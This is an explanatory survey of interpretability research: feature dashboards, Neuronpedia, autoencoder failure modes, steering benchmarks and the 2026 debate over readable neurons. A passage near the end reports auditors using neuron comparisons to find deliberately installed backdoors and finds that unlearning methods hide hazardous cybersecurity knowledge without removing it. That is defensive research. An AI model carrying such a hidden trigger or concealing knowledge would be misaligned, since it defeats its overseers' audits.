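Some sites also have a box where visitors can test a feature's description on their own text, including text that almost fits it. Kerrigan and colleagues found that a passage copied from the top examples may give different activations in the box, because the site shows only a snippet and the activation can depend on earlier text. The five doctoral students who tried their tool asked to see whole texts, and most also wanted to see all the features active on a text at once.

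Finally, steering tests whether the feature can change what the model writes. A common method fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value α:

x(new) = x + (α − f) · d

where f is now this feature's current activation and d is its direction. If f is 2 and α is 10, the site adds 8 times the direction to the model's activations and lets the model continue. Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10 and fixed the Arabic feature at its highest observed value. They found that text generated in this way matched their interpretations of the features.

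Most pages also have an automatically generated description at the top, which is less reliable than the panels below it. For example, Neuronpedia gives two descriptions of one GPT-2 feature, both generated from the same kind of evidence. The GPT-4o-mini description is "references to blog posts and articles", while the GPT-3.5 description starts with a statement that there is no clear pattern, followed by suggestions of technical details, data visualisation projects and study guides.

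### Viewers for larger models

In 2024 researchers trained sparse autoencoders on far larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues described comes from the Claude autoencoders. OpenAI and Anthropic put viewers for some of the features online, where visitors could browse prepared examples. Neither company released its model's weights, so outside researchers couldn't run new experiments on the features.

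Gemma Scope is a collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind for the Gemma 2 models. Anyone can download these models, so a website can run them on a visitor's text or steer them on request. Gemma Scope 2 covers the newer Gemma 3 models, and Neuronpedia was still completing some of the collection's dashboards in January 2026. Both collections also include transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input instead of reproducing a single set of activations.

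### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia hosts both Gemma Scope collections and many others. Its creator, Johnny Lin, writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that it started in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, with data from OpenAI and Neuroscope.

The site soon became a game, with pixel art and a shop for virtual items. Players looked at a neuron's examples and wrote a description, a language model scored it, and the best players appeared on a leaderboard. Players submitted more than 10,000 descriptions, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. However, a less accurate description could get a higher score. If a neuron fired on "cat" only after a colour, for example, "the word 'cat'" could still score higher than "cat with a colour before it".

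Lin came to think that the game addressed only one part of one research question. In early 2024, under the direction of the researcher Joseph Bloom, Neuronpedia dropped the game and began hosting sparse autoencoders and tools for researchers. It also let programs request its data and steer models. On 31 March 2025 Lin released the site's code and more than four terabytes of data, covering 11 models, over 60 million features and similar items, and over 50 million descriptions. Researchers could then run their own copies of the site, including private ones for unpublished work.

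The next large addition was attribution graphs, which connect many features to explain one prediction. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced them on 29 May, and Neuronpedia provided the website. Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) reported that users had made almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June.

To make a graph, a visitor types a prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet", and the site finds the transcoder features that contributed to the next word. One of these features appears to fire at the end of plural subjects, which would help the model choose "are" over "is". The method keeps the model's attention patterns and scaling factors fixed at their values for that prompt. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of earlier features, so an earlier feature with an activation of 2 and a connecting weight of 1.5 makes a direct contribution of exactly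 3.

Hanna and colleagues point out two limits of these graphs. Because attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Each graph also has error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. If much of the influence passes through these nodes, the graph may miss important mechanisms. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the graphs with attention that Neuronpedia added for one small model in April 2026.

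The graphs also needed short, accurate labels, so Neuronpedia changed how it wrote them. Its older method mainly used the tokens on which a feature fired, and described one feature as "citation numbers". The newer method also uses the words a feature promotes and the tokens that come next in its examples. It labels the same feature "say 8", because the next token was always "8". The words this feature promoted were unrelated to 8, so only the tokens that followed revealed the pattern.

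Lin and colleagues made a dashboard for an experimental OpenAI model trained on Python code. Because both positive and negative activations carry meaning in this model, the dashboard shows the most positive and most negative examples side by side, with separate descriptions. One neuron had its most positive activations on the keyword "for" and its most negative on the function name "sorted".

In June 2026 Neuronpedia also expanded beyond features and neurons to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from one token to another. It adopted the viewer from *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which is modelled on feature dashboards, with pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) shows a head that helps a model repeat a beetle's Latin name. At each part of the name, lines on the page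 lead back to what followed that part earlier in the text. Visitors can find such heads by ranking all the heads on precomputed measures.

Neuronpedia added natural language autoencoders in May and a viewer for the Jacobian lens in July. The Jacobian lens is a method for finding words that a model may be representing internally but hasn't written. Neuronpedia returned to ordinary neurons in November 2026, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

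By then Neuronpedia let visitors search over 50 million features and other directions, either by the meaning of their descriptions or by entering a passage to see which features it activated most. The passage search is more reliable for finding everything involved in a behaviour, because it doesn't depend on accurate descriptions.

### Features of a random network

Heap and colleagues' experiment with random weights showed that a feature's page can be easy to read even when the network behind it has learned nothing. In one version, they replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They then used the fuzzing test introduced by Paulo and colleagues to score descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder.

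In the largest model, scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, and its scores were close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in small models, which may be why Bricken and colleagues had found a difference when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model.

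One likely explanation is that the structure comes from the text. Suppose the vectors entering a layer are x = Dz, where z lists the few concepts present and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder can still find the concepts. A random network can easily have a feature for the word "nature", because every occurrence of that word enters the network as the same vector.

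Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks in what the features responded to. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires only on "nature" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but stayed low in random networks. The researchers therefore conclude only that high average scores don't show that autoencoders have found something the model learned, not that autoencoders fail on trained models.

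Bricken and colleagues had already given a partial answer to this problem. Their autoencoder learned only from activations, without information about how the rest of the model used them. If a feature fires on Arabic text and also makes Arabic output more likely, the second effect must come from the model's later weights. A random network might have a readable feature for Arabic, but there would be no reason for that feature to promote Arabic words. The words a feature promotes and the effects of steering with it are therefore better evidence of learning than any number of top examples.

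### Splitting and absorption

The features on a site also depend on how many the autoencoder can learn. Bricken and colleagues' smallest autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. Their autoencoder with 4,096 features had three. One fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The researchers didn't understand the third at first, but then found that it fired more on strings that encode ordinary text. The autoencoder with 16,384 features had many more base64 features. One of the larger autoencoders had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts.

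Bricken and colleagues see this splitting as a change of resolution: a small autoencoder gives a summary and a larger one adds detail. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a fault, because splitting "mathematics" into algebra, geometry and so on can hide the general concept that the model uses. The base64 features show that the detail can be real. But if the number of features changes with the size of the autoencoder, a page for one feature isn't evidence that the model itself has exactly that unit.

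In absorption, which is harder to defend, a feature for words starting with S may fail to fire on "short" because a feature for the word "short" represents that information instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "short" needs an activation of 3 from the "starts with S" feature and 4 from its own. If the "short" feature's direction shifts to include the S information, it can represent both with an activation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, instead of a total of 7 across two features.

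| | Separate features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the two features on "short" | 3 and 4 | 0 and 5 |
| Sum of activations over all ten words | 34 | 32 |
| Jin and colleagues' measure over all ten words | 13.5 | 14 |

The ordinary penalty is lower with absorption, for the same reason that it was lower with one feature than with two for the activations (3, 4). It helps an autoencoder find useful combinations, but it also makes general features fail to activate on some examples where they apply. Jin and colleagues' measure squares each feature's activations, adds them up over a batch of examples, takes the square root, and then adds the results for the two features. This gives the separate arrangement a lower penalty. They apply the penalty more strongly to features with similar directions, so that unrelated features don't merge, and report less splitting and absorption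 with no loss of reconstruction quality.

A visitor would not notice absorption from the top examples, which would all start with S, but could find it quickly by typing in a list of words that start with S.

### Weak activations and misleading maxima

Like most features, the Arabic feature was less reliable at low activations. In blind ratings, Bricken and colleagues found that stronger activations generally fitted a feature's description better than weaker ones. They suggest that a feature's direction may be slightly off, so that it also responds weakly to something else. They acknowledge that the usual argument for discounting weak activations, that they affect the output less, is secure only for a one-layer model.

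A feature's highest activation can also be misleading. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled "monetary values and financial information" with a listed maximum of 156. The feature reaches that value only on the marker that begins every text, not on text about money. Someone who used the maximum to choose a steering strength could push the feature far beyond its normal range. The paper also found features that fire on more than 90 percent of tokens, which no specific description could fit. Readers could detect both problems from the histogram and the share of active tokens, but not from the label.

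Some labels badly misdescribe their features. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested a feature that Neuronpedia described as web development instructions, and none of the texts generated to match that description activated it. Another label, "third-person singular verbs", belonged to a feature that responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These examples come from researchers promoting a rival method of description, so they don't show how common such failures are.

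Another useful check is to repeat the training. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers from different random starting points and matched each feature in one to the most similar feature in the other. The median correlation between the activations of matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This suggests that many features are not specific to one training run.

The features that look most important may be the least repeatable. In some models, a few huge activations account for nearly all the variation, up to 99.9 percent of which lies along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that each autoencoder builds this direction from a different set of features. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. Reconstruction scores don't reveal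 the problem, because an autoencoder that misses a third of the remaining 0.1 percent still explains more than 99.9 percent of the variation.

To fix this, they remove that direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that reappeared from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Much of the instability therefore came from the training setup, and sites that rank features by importance should check for it.

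### Steering compared with simple baselines

If a feature represents a concept, forcing it on should be a good way to make a model write about that concept. *AxBench* (2025) tested this and found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. Asking the model to include the concept, for example, worked much better than steering its features.

In the test, a model answers an ordinary request while a method tries to bring in a concept such as baseball. Another language model gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the request, and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

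score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/request + 1/concept)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any mark is 0, the score is 0, so a method can't succeed by repeating "baseball" and ignoring the request. This scoring fits practical needs well, because steering that makes the text incoherent is of little use.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench tested autoencoders unfairly. AxBench used features that already had labels on Neuronpedia and applied the same steering strength to all of them. Jørgensen and Hansen chose features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. For each feature, they looked for a tag that matched the posts on which it fired often. They then removed features that seemed to have little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each.

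With these changes, steering came close to LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of extra weights, but it still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting has an unfair advantage because the model was trained to follow instructions. The unfairness matters when testing whether features represent concepts, but not to someone who just wants a model to write about baseball.

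The result suggests that part of the original failure came from choosing the wrong features or the wrong strength, so AxBench is weaker evidence against the features themselves than it first appeared. However, this method needs at least 50 tagged posts for each concept, and researchers valued sparse autoencoders because they can find concepts without labelled data.

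## The dispute over whether single neurons are readable, 2026

Researchers turned to learned features largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped spread that view, argued that it was mostly wrong. He had studied the neurons of InceptionV1 and GPT-2 at OpenAI, and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He begins his argument with one neuron in InceptionV1.

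### Cat faces and car fronts

The neuron is number 55 in layer 4e, written 4e:55. Its diverse optimised images in *Feature Visualization* (2017) showed cats, foxes and cars. In 2020 *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, used it as an example of a polysemantic neuron. Cats and cars have nothing obvious in common, so 4e:55 became standard evidence that networks put unrelated concepts in the same neuron. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues wrote that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

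In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread this evidence, and that 4e:55 detects a pointed V shape that flares outwards. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese article about the essay, fox faces, rising flames and jets of water can also excite the neuron, while soft, round shapes usually suppress it.

Another Chinese article, 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains how his team reached this conclusion. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so searching for an image that most activates a neuron tends to add whiskers and fur, and viewers then mistake the neuron for an animal detector. The team adjusted the search so that its images activated the network along the same paths as real photographs. They also looked at what lowered the neuron's value most, which included round faces, balls and wheels. InceptionV1's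 ReLUs remove these negative values, but the values help show which property the neuron measures.

The V shape is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it also covers the flames and the water. However, people are good at finding something in common between any two pictures once they know to look for it. Drawings would be a stronger test, as they were for the curve detectors. If plain Vs on a blank background excite 4e:55 about as much as cats do, the shape is enough to explain the response. If they excite it only weakly, the neuron is probably responding to more than the shape.

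*Zoom In* also introduced superposition, using a circuit in which a car detector in one layer fed several neurons in the next that seemed to detect dogs. Cammarata and his co-authors thought that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that a later neuron could recover it from the combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. According to 雷峰网, his team traced gradients and switched off connections, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, including the front of a car. The signal then goes on to both the car and dog classes.

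Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the shape that superposition requires. The closest example in language models may be three neurons that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found in 2023, whose sum separated "social security" from every other pair of tokens. But the researchers computed the sum themselves, which shows that a later layer could read the combination but not that one does.

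### Old networks and weak tools

Cammarata blames two ordinary problems for the apparent mess in InceptionV1. Its design made the later layers overflow, and the tools of the time made them look even less coherent than they were. When he and his colleagues first studied the last layer, they could easily interpret almost none of its neurons. He estimates that 99 to 100 percent are easy to interpret after improvements to the design, with the same training data and model size.

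The improved network is a ConvNeXt, according to DeepTech深科技, and one of the changes is residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Without them, a layer has to re-encode everything that later layers need, including information it does not use itself. This would explain why the last layers of an older network are so crowded.

The claim seems to conflict with the two-photograph experiments. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found the test slightly harder for people with ConvNeXt than with InceptionV1, and the automated version gave InceptionV1 the highest score of 835 models. Both results could be right, because the experiments sampled units from across each network, whereas Cammarata's 99 percent refers to the last layer of a network he trained himself. The two-photograph test used participants with no stake in the answer, so running it on that layer would show whether other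 people find those neurons as clear as he does.

### How a neuron comes to have several meanings

Many neurons respond to things that look different, which Cammarata explains by what he calls recursive generalization. In his account, a neuron starts with one job and develops related ones during training, and those lead to others in turn. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

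Recursive generalization and superposition give different explanations for why two concepts share a neuron. Under superposition, a network can pair any two concepts that rarely occur at the same time, so the pairing is arbitrary. In recursive generalization, each new meaning is close to an older one, and finding the path between them reveals something about the network.

To separate the two explanations, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If networks use superposition when they run out of room, such a severe cut should produce neurons that respond to arbitrary mixtures of features. Instead, 雷峰网 reports, one neuron replaced ten curve detectors for different angles, and two others responded to various kinds of circles. Cammarata also trained versions of his improved network that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. The smaller versions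 had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for particular cars.

The layer with 10 neurons is a less severe test than it sounds. Curves and circles appear in a large share of photographs, so representing them in overlapping directions would cause constant interference. Someone who believes in superposition could therefore still expect the network to merge similar curves. The networks of different sizes are better evidence because cars are much rarer than curves.

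The theory may also seem to fit almost any neuron, because a determined reader can connect almost any two phrases through a chain of small steps. Checkpoints saved during training provide a check, because they show whether the neuron responded to "diy" before it responded to "do it yourself". Cammarata has watched neurons grow in this way and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

### The two ends of a gated neuron

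Cammarata's figures for language models count "poles" instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, and poles matter because most current language models use gated neurons. The usual kind is called SwiGLU:

a = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The gate, g·x, determines how much signal passes through the neuron. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly 0.

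| Gate, g·x | SiLU of the gate | u·x | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −0.14 | −2 | 0.28 |

An open gate therefore allows strong activations in both directions. At an activation of 5.72, the neuron adds 5.72 times its output vector, v, to the model's running total for the token. At −5.72 it subtracts the same amount, which promotes the words that v suppresses. Positive and negative activations have different causes and opposite effects, so each needs its own page, with its own examples, description and list of promoted words.

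In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. They found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

The 2023 project at OpenAI, which Cammarata started, could interpret about 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons by its most generous measure. DeepTech深科技 points out that the study that reported 90 percent used different models, tools and definitions. The 90 percent figure is also higher because it counts poles, the two ends of a neuron, instead of whole neurons. If 90 percent of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81 percent of neurons have one job at each end, and most of those neurons have two jobs in total.

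Cammarata acknowledges how much the figure depends on choices such as how far down the activation range to look. The strongest activations of a neuron for the Titanic concern the ship, while weaker ones concern other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Whether the neuron has one function or three is partly a matter of taste. Tools that show only the preceding text can also miss why a neuron fired. Some of the Titanic neuron's seemingly unrelated activations turned out to come just before the word "boat". He thinks the exact percentage matters less than why things share a neuron, and included a number because early readers of the essay felt lost without one.

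### Circuits made of neurons

Other researchers had already begun to return to neurons. In January 2026 Arora and colleagues found that explaining a given behaviour did not take far more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. If concepts were spread across neurons, it should have taken far more.

A summary of their paper, *Literature Review*, points to two choices behind the result. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations rather than the MLP block's output, whose individual coordinates have no special role. They also used a newer attribution method, RelP, to estimate how much each neuron contributed. Neurons' poor reputation may therefore come partly from using the wrong values or estimating the neurons' importance badly.

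Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement, such as whether the model continues with "is" or "are". They also traced how a model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, as in Dallas to Texas to Austin. Their graphs use the model's own neurons, so there is no need to train a sparse autoencoder first or to add error nodes for the activations it fails to reproduce.

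This is good evidence that neurons are a practical unit for tracing circuits. It doesn't show that a person can read each of the 100 neurons, because a small circuit can still contain neurons that nobody understands.

### Removing the weak activations

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) presented the technical results that accompany Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token, and a shared expert runs on every token.

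Tigges and colleagues first tested whether the model depends on its weak activations. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the chosen experts' activations to zero, leaving 320 of 4,096 neurons in a layer, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. If weak activations have so little effect, much of what makes a neuron hard to describe may matter little to the model's performance. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their range and below the 3rd.

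The result weakens the objection that top examples leave out most of what a neuron does. In ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng found that the top tenth of images accounted for only 31 percent of a channel's effect. The neurons in this language model seem to depend much more on their extremes. But 3 percent at each end includes far more than the 20 strongest texts on a typical page, so there is still reason to sample below the very top.

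In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a study of 23 open models, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched. When the shared expert's neurons were also counted, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowered this to 12 percent for the same rise in loss, compared with the 7.8 percent implied by the original figure.

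inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons each model must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion weights, and 17 of the 23 were dense, meaning that they have no router and use all their neurons on every token. In every dense family the share fell as models grew, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Google's Gemma 3. But the total number of Gemma 3 neurons grew 36-fold, so the number that the model needs went up.

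| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may arise because the limit is set at 2.9 percent of the model's loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so they are allowed less error. The limit is 0.087 for a loss of 3, but 0.058 for a loss of 2. This probably doesn't account for a twentyfold rise.

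The numbers show how many neurons a reader would have to consider, not whether any one of them is readable. Someone with a perfect description of every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model would still have 286,000 to consider for one token. Arora and colleagues needed only 100 neurons because these just had to control the choice between a singular and a plural verb, whereas the loss covers everything the model predicts.

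The study also raised the possibility that a neuron in an expert activates most strongly on only a few kinds of token because the router sends that expert little else. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering program grouped the same tokens without the router. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. In that model, the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the router may explain less of the neurons' apparent selectivity.

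### Testing descriptions by prediction

Tigges and colleagues also redefined what it means for a neuron to have a single function. For each firing, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, then grouped firings with similar circuits into "modes". A neuron that fires on two unlike kinds of text can still have a single mode if the model computes and uses both firings in the same way. Most neurons had either one mode or one with a much larger effect than the others. One exception they describe is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

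AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and these were tested in several ways. Given only a description, a judge model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The test was easier than that figure suggests, because the comparison was with random text, which seldom contains passages that almost fit the description.

The simulation test was more demanding. A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token from the description, and the researchers replaced the real activations with these predictions. Suppose that switching the neuron off raises the loss on some text from 2.00 to 2.10, and that a simulation could at best lower it to 2.02, a recovery of 0.08. If the simulated activations lower the loss to about 2.04, they recover 73 percent of that 0.08, the figure Tigges and colleagues report for strong activations. Unlike a correlation, this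 measure gives the most weight to the errors that most affect the model's loss.

Agents also used the descriptions to write new texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Thompson and colleagues had beaten the best dataset examples in 2024, but they used gradients and hundreds of rounds of trial and error. The agents' success from descriptions alone is good evidence that the descriptions capture what makes the neurons fire most strongly.

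A related test on 200 randomly chosen neurons, described by DeepTech深科技, best addresses the problem of near misses. For each neuron, agents wrote some texts that should activate it and others that were similar in meaning but shouldn't. Among the descriptions of positive activations that the team could properly evaluate, 76 percent of the matching texts activated the neuron strongly, and 11 percent of the near misses also activated it. In 2023 Huang and colleagues found that neurons fired on 64 percent of the words that fitted their descriptions, even though the researchers had picked neurons with some of the best-scoring descriptions. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but descriptions have clearly improved, even if they are still wrong for about one matching text in four.

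### Reading what a neuron adds

Several weeks after the essay appeared, Shone and Dunlap, working with Anthropic, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They used a tool called the Jacobian lens to examine what a neuron contributes when it fires.

The older method, multiplying a neuron's output vector by the vocabulary matrix, tends to fail in the early layers, because later layers transform the vector before it reaches the vocabulary. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to take those layers into account. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains it, one nudges the model's activations at a given layer and records how the final layer moves. Averaging over many prompts and positions gives a matrix, J, for that layer. The word scores for a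 neuron are then

scores = W · J · v

where W is the vocabulary matrix and v is the neuron's output vector.

In a simplified example, each vector has two numbers, and the vocabulary matrix uses the first to score "green" and the second to score "John". A neuron in an early layer adds (1, 0), which the older method interprets as "green". If the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9) on average, the lens gives "John" a score of 0.9 and "green" a score of 0.2.

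Because J is an average, it can be inaccurate for any particular text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add a lot of noise to it. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each, and combines the matrices with weights that mostly discard the bad clusters.

Shone and Dunlap's main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that contributes the name "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by what makes it fire, because computer security and the Bible are unrelated, but it has a single function if judged by what it adds. The automated description of when it fires, from Choi and colleagues' database, doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only for its negative activations,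 so the name comes from the reverse of its output vector and would also be missing from a list of the words that the vector itself promotes.

In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This is compatible with the earlier evidence that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, and suggests that many of those inputs require the same contribution. The figure depends on the lens, which reads concepts as words. The lens may miss a second contribution that has no convenient word or only helps later neurons with their calculations.

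They also looked at two other reasons researchers had given up on neurons. One was that a model seems to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer. But when they moved a neuron's output to a different layer, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The other was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They agree with the earlier work on this, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. However, those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a reader could still follow how the model recalled it.

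### Using neurons as detectors and controls

A description of a neuron is more convincing if people can use it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using their top examples, automated descriptions and lens readings. The method needs no labels or training, and it generally did better than keyword or similarity search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

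Shone and Dunlap steered the model by adding a neuron's existing output vector to the model's activations. This changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. In normal use, the neuron adds this vector whenever its inputs activate it, so they describe a neuron as a steering vector that depends on context.

They also compared each neuron in a model before and after further training. In models with deliberately installed faults, such as a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger), the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. It also suggested that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Such comparisons are easier with neurons than with features learned by a sparse autoencoder, because further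 training leaves the set of neurons unchanged but might require retraining the autoencoder.

The researchers picked the neurons for these experiments, so the results provide little evidence about a typical neuron. They do show that a model contains useful, readable neurons and that an agent can find them, which is enough for many applications.

### What the critics dispute

Some readers saw Cammarata's essay as a turning point for the field, and others were unimpressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's interview with Cammarata, includes three sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier. "Hunch" was a fair description in October, when Cammarata himself was presenting a working hypothesis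 with preliminary numbers, but it is harder to defend after the November results from Tigges and colleagues.

Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a top model's inner workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because a person might know what every neuron responds to and still have no idea how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who built Neuroscope, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture of interpretability much.

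Cammarata accepted in the interview that some people had taken his claims too far. He also said that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. This is a large concession, because if important concepts exist only in combinations, reading single neurons would not reveal them.

A different objection concerns the text that researchers use. testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work but recalls that people first wanted to interpret models so they could explain harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations and predict it before anyone sees it. On this view, how hard interpretability looks depends on the dataset, and ordinary text makes it look easy. The BERT neurons whose meaning changed from one dataset to the next are an early example.

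The averages in the Goodfire results are consistent with this. If a model's loss is 2, a rise of 2.9 percent is 0.058 per token. The rise could reflect slightly worse predictions on every token, or it could come entirely from one token in a hundred, each with a loss 5.8 higher. On those tokens, the model would give the right answer about 1/330 of its former probability. The average can't distinguish these cases, and the second would be serious if the affected tokens were the ones a safety researcher cared about.

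A large dataset alone doesn't solve the problem either. If a cause of a neuron's firing appears once in 20 billion tokens on average, a dataset of 10 billion tokens has about a 61 percent chance of not containing it. Letting agents write new inputs is the most promising response, because they aren't limited to what a dataset contains. But an agent that works from a description of the neuron will mostly write texts that fit the description, and may never produce one that contains the missing cause.

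### Neuron databases in late 2026

The renewed interest has produced new places to look up neurons. Goodfire published a neuron atlas alongside the paper by Tigges and colleagues, and Cammarata's essay links to a browser for the improved vision network. He calls it the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. On 9 November 2026 Neuronpedia announced pages for 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million community explanations, which could cover at most about 15 percent of those neurons.

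*Neuron Persona Library* catalogues how neurons change a model's output instead of what activates them. Its makers took each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, pushed the model along that neuron's output vector and then against it, and asked "Who are you?" each time. Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220, or about 4 percent, identified the speaker as someone or something other than an AI. One reply, produced by pushing the model along the output vector of neuron 271 in layer 7, identified the speaker as a smallpox virus.

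The site is entertaining, and its method is clear enough for others to repeat. But the pushes are very large, starting at 1.25 times the typical length of the model's whole activation vector and shrinking only if the reply is incoherent. A neuron in normal use may never have an effect of that size, so the smallpox reply doesn't show that neuron 271 is a smallpox neuron. Pushing the model equally far in random directions would be a useful comparison, since some of those pushes might also produce strange personas. The makers also warn that they used only one prompt and that no person has checked the labels, which Claude Haiku wrote. When they repeated 580 clear cases with the prompts grouped differently for processing, 536 gave the same persona.
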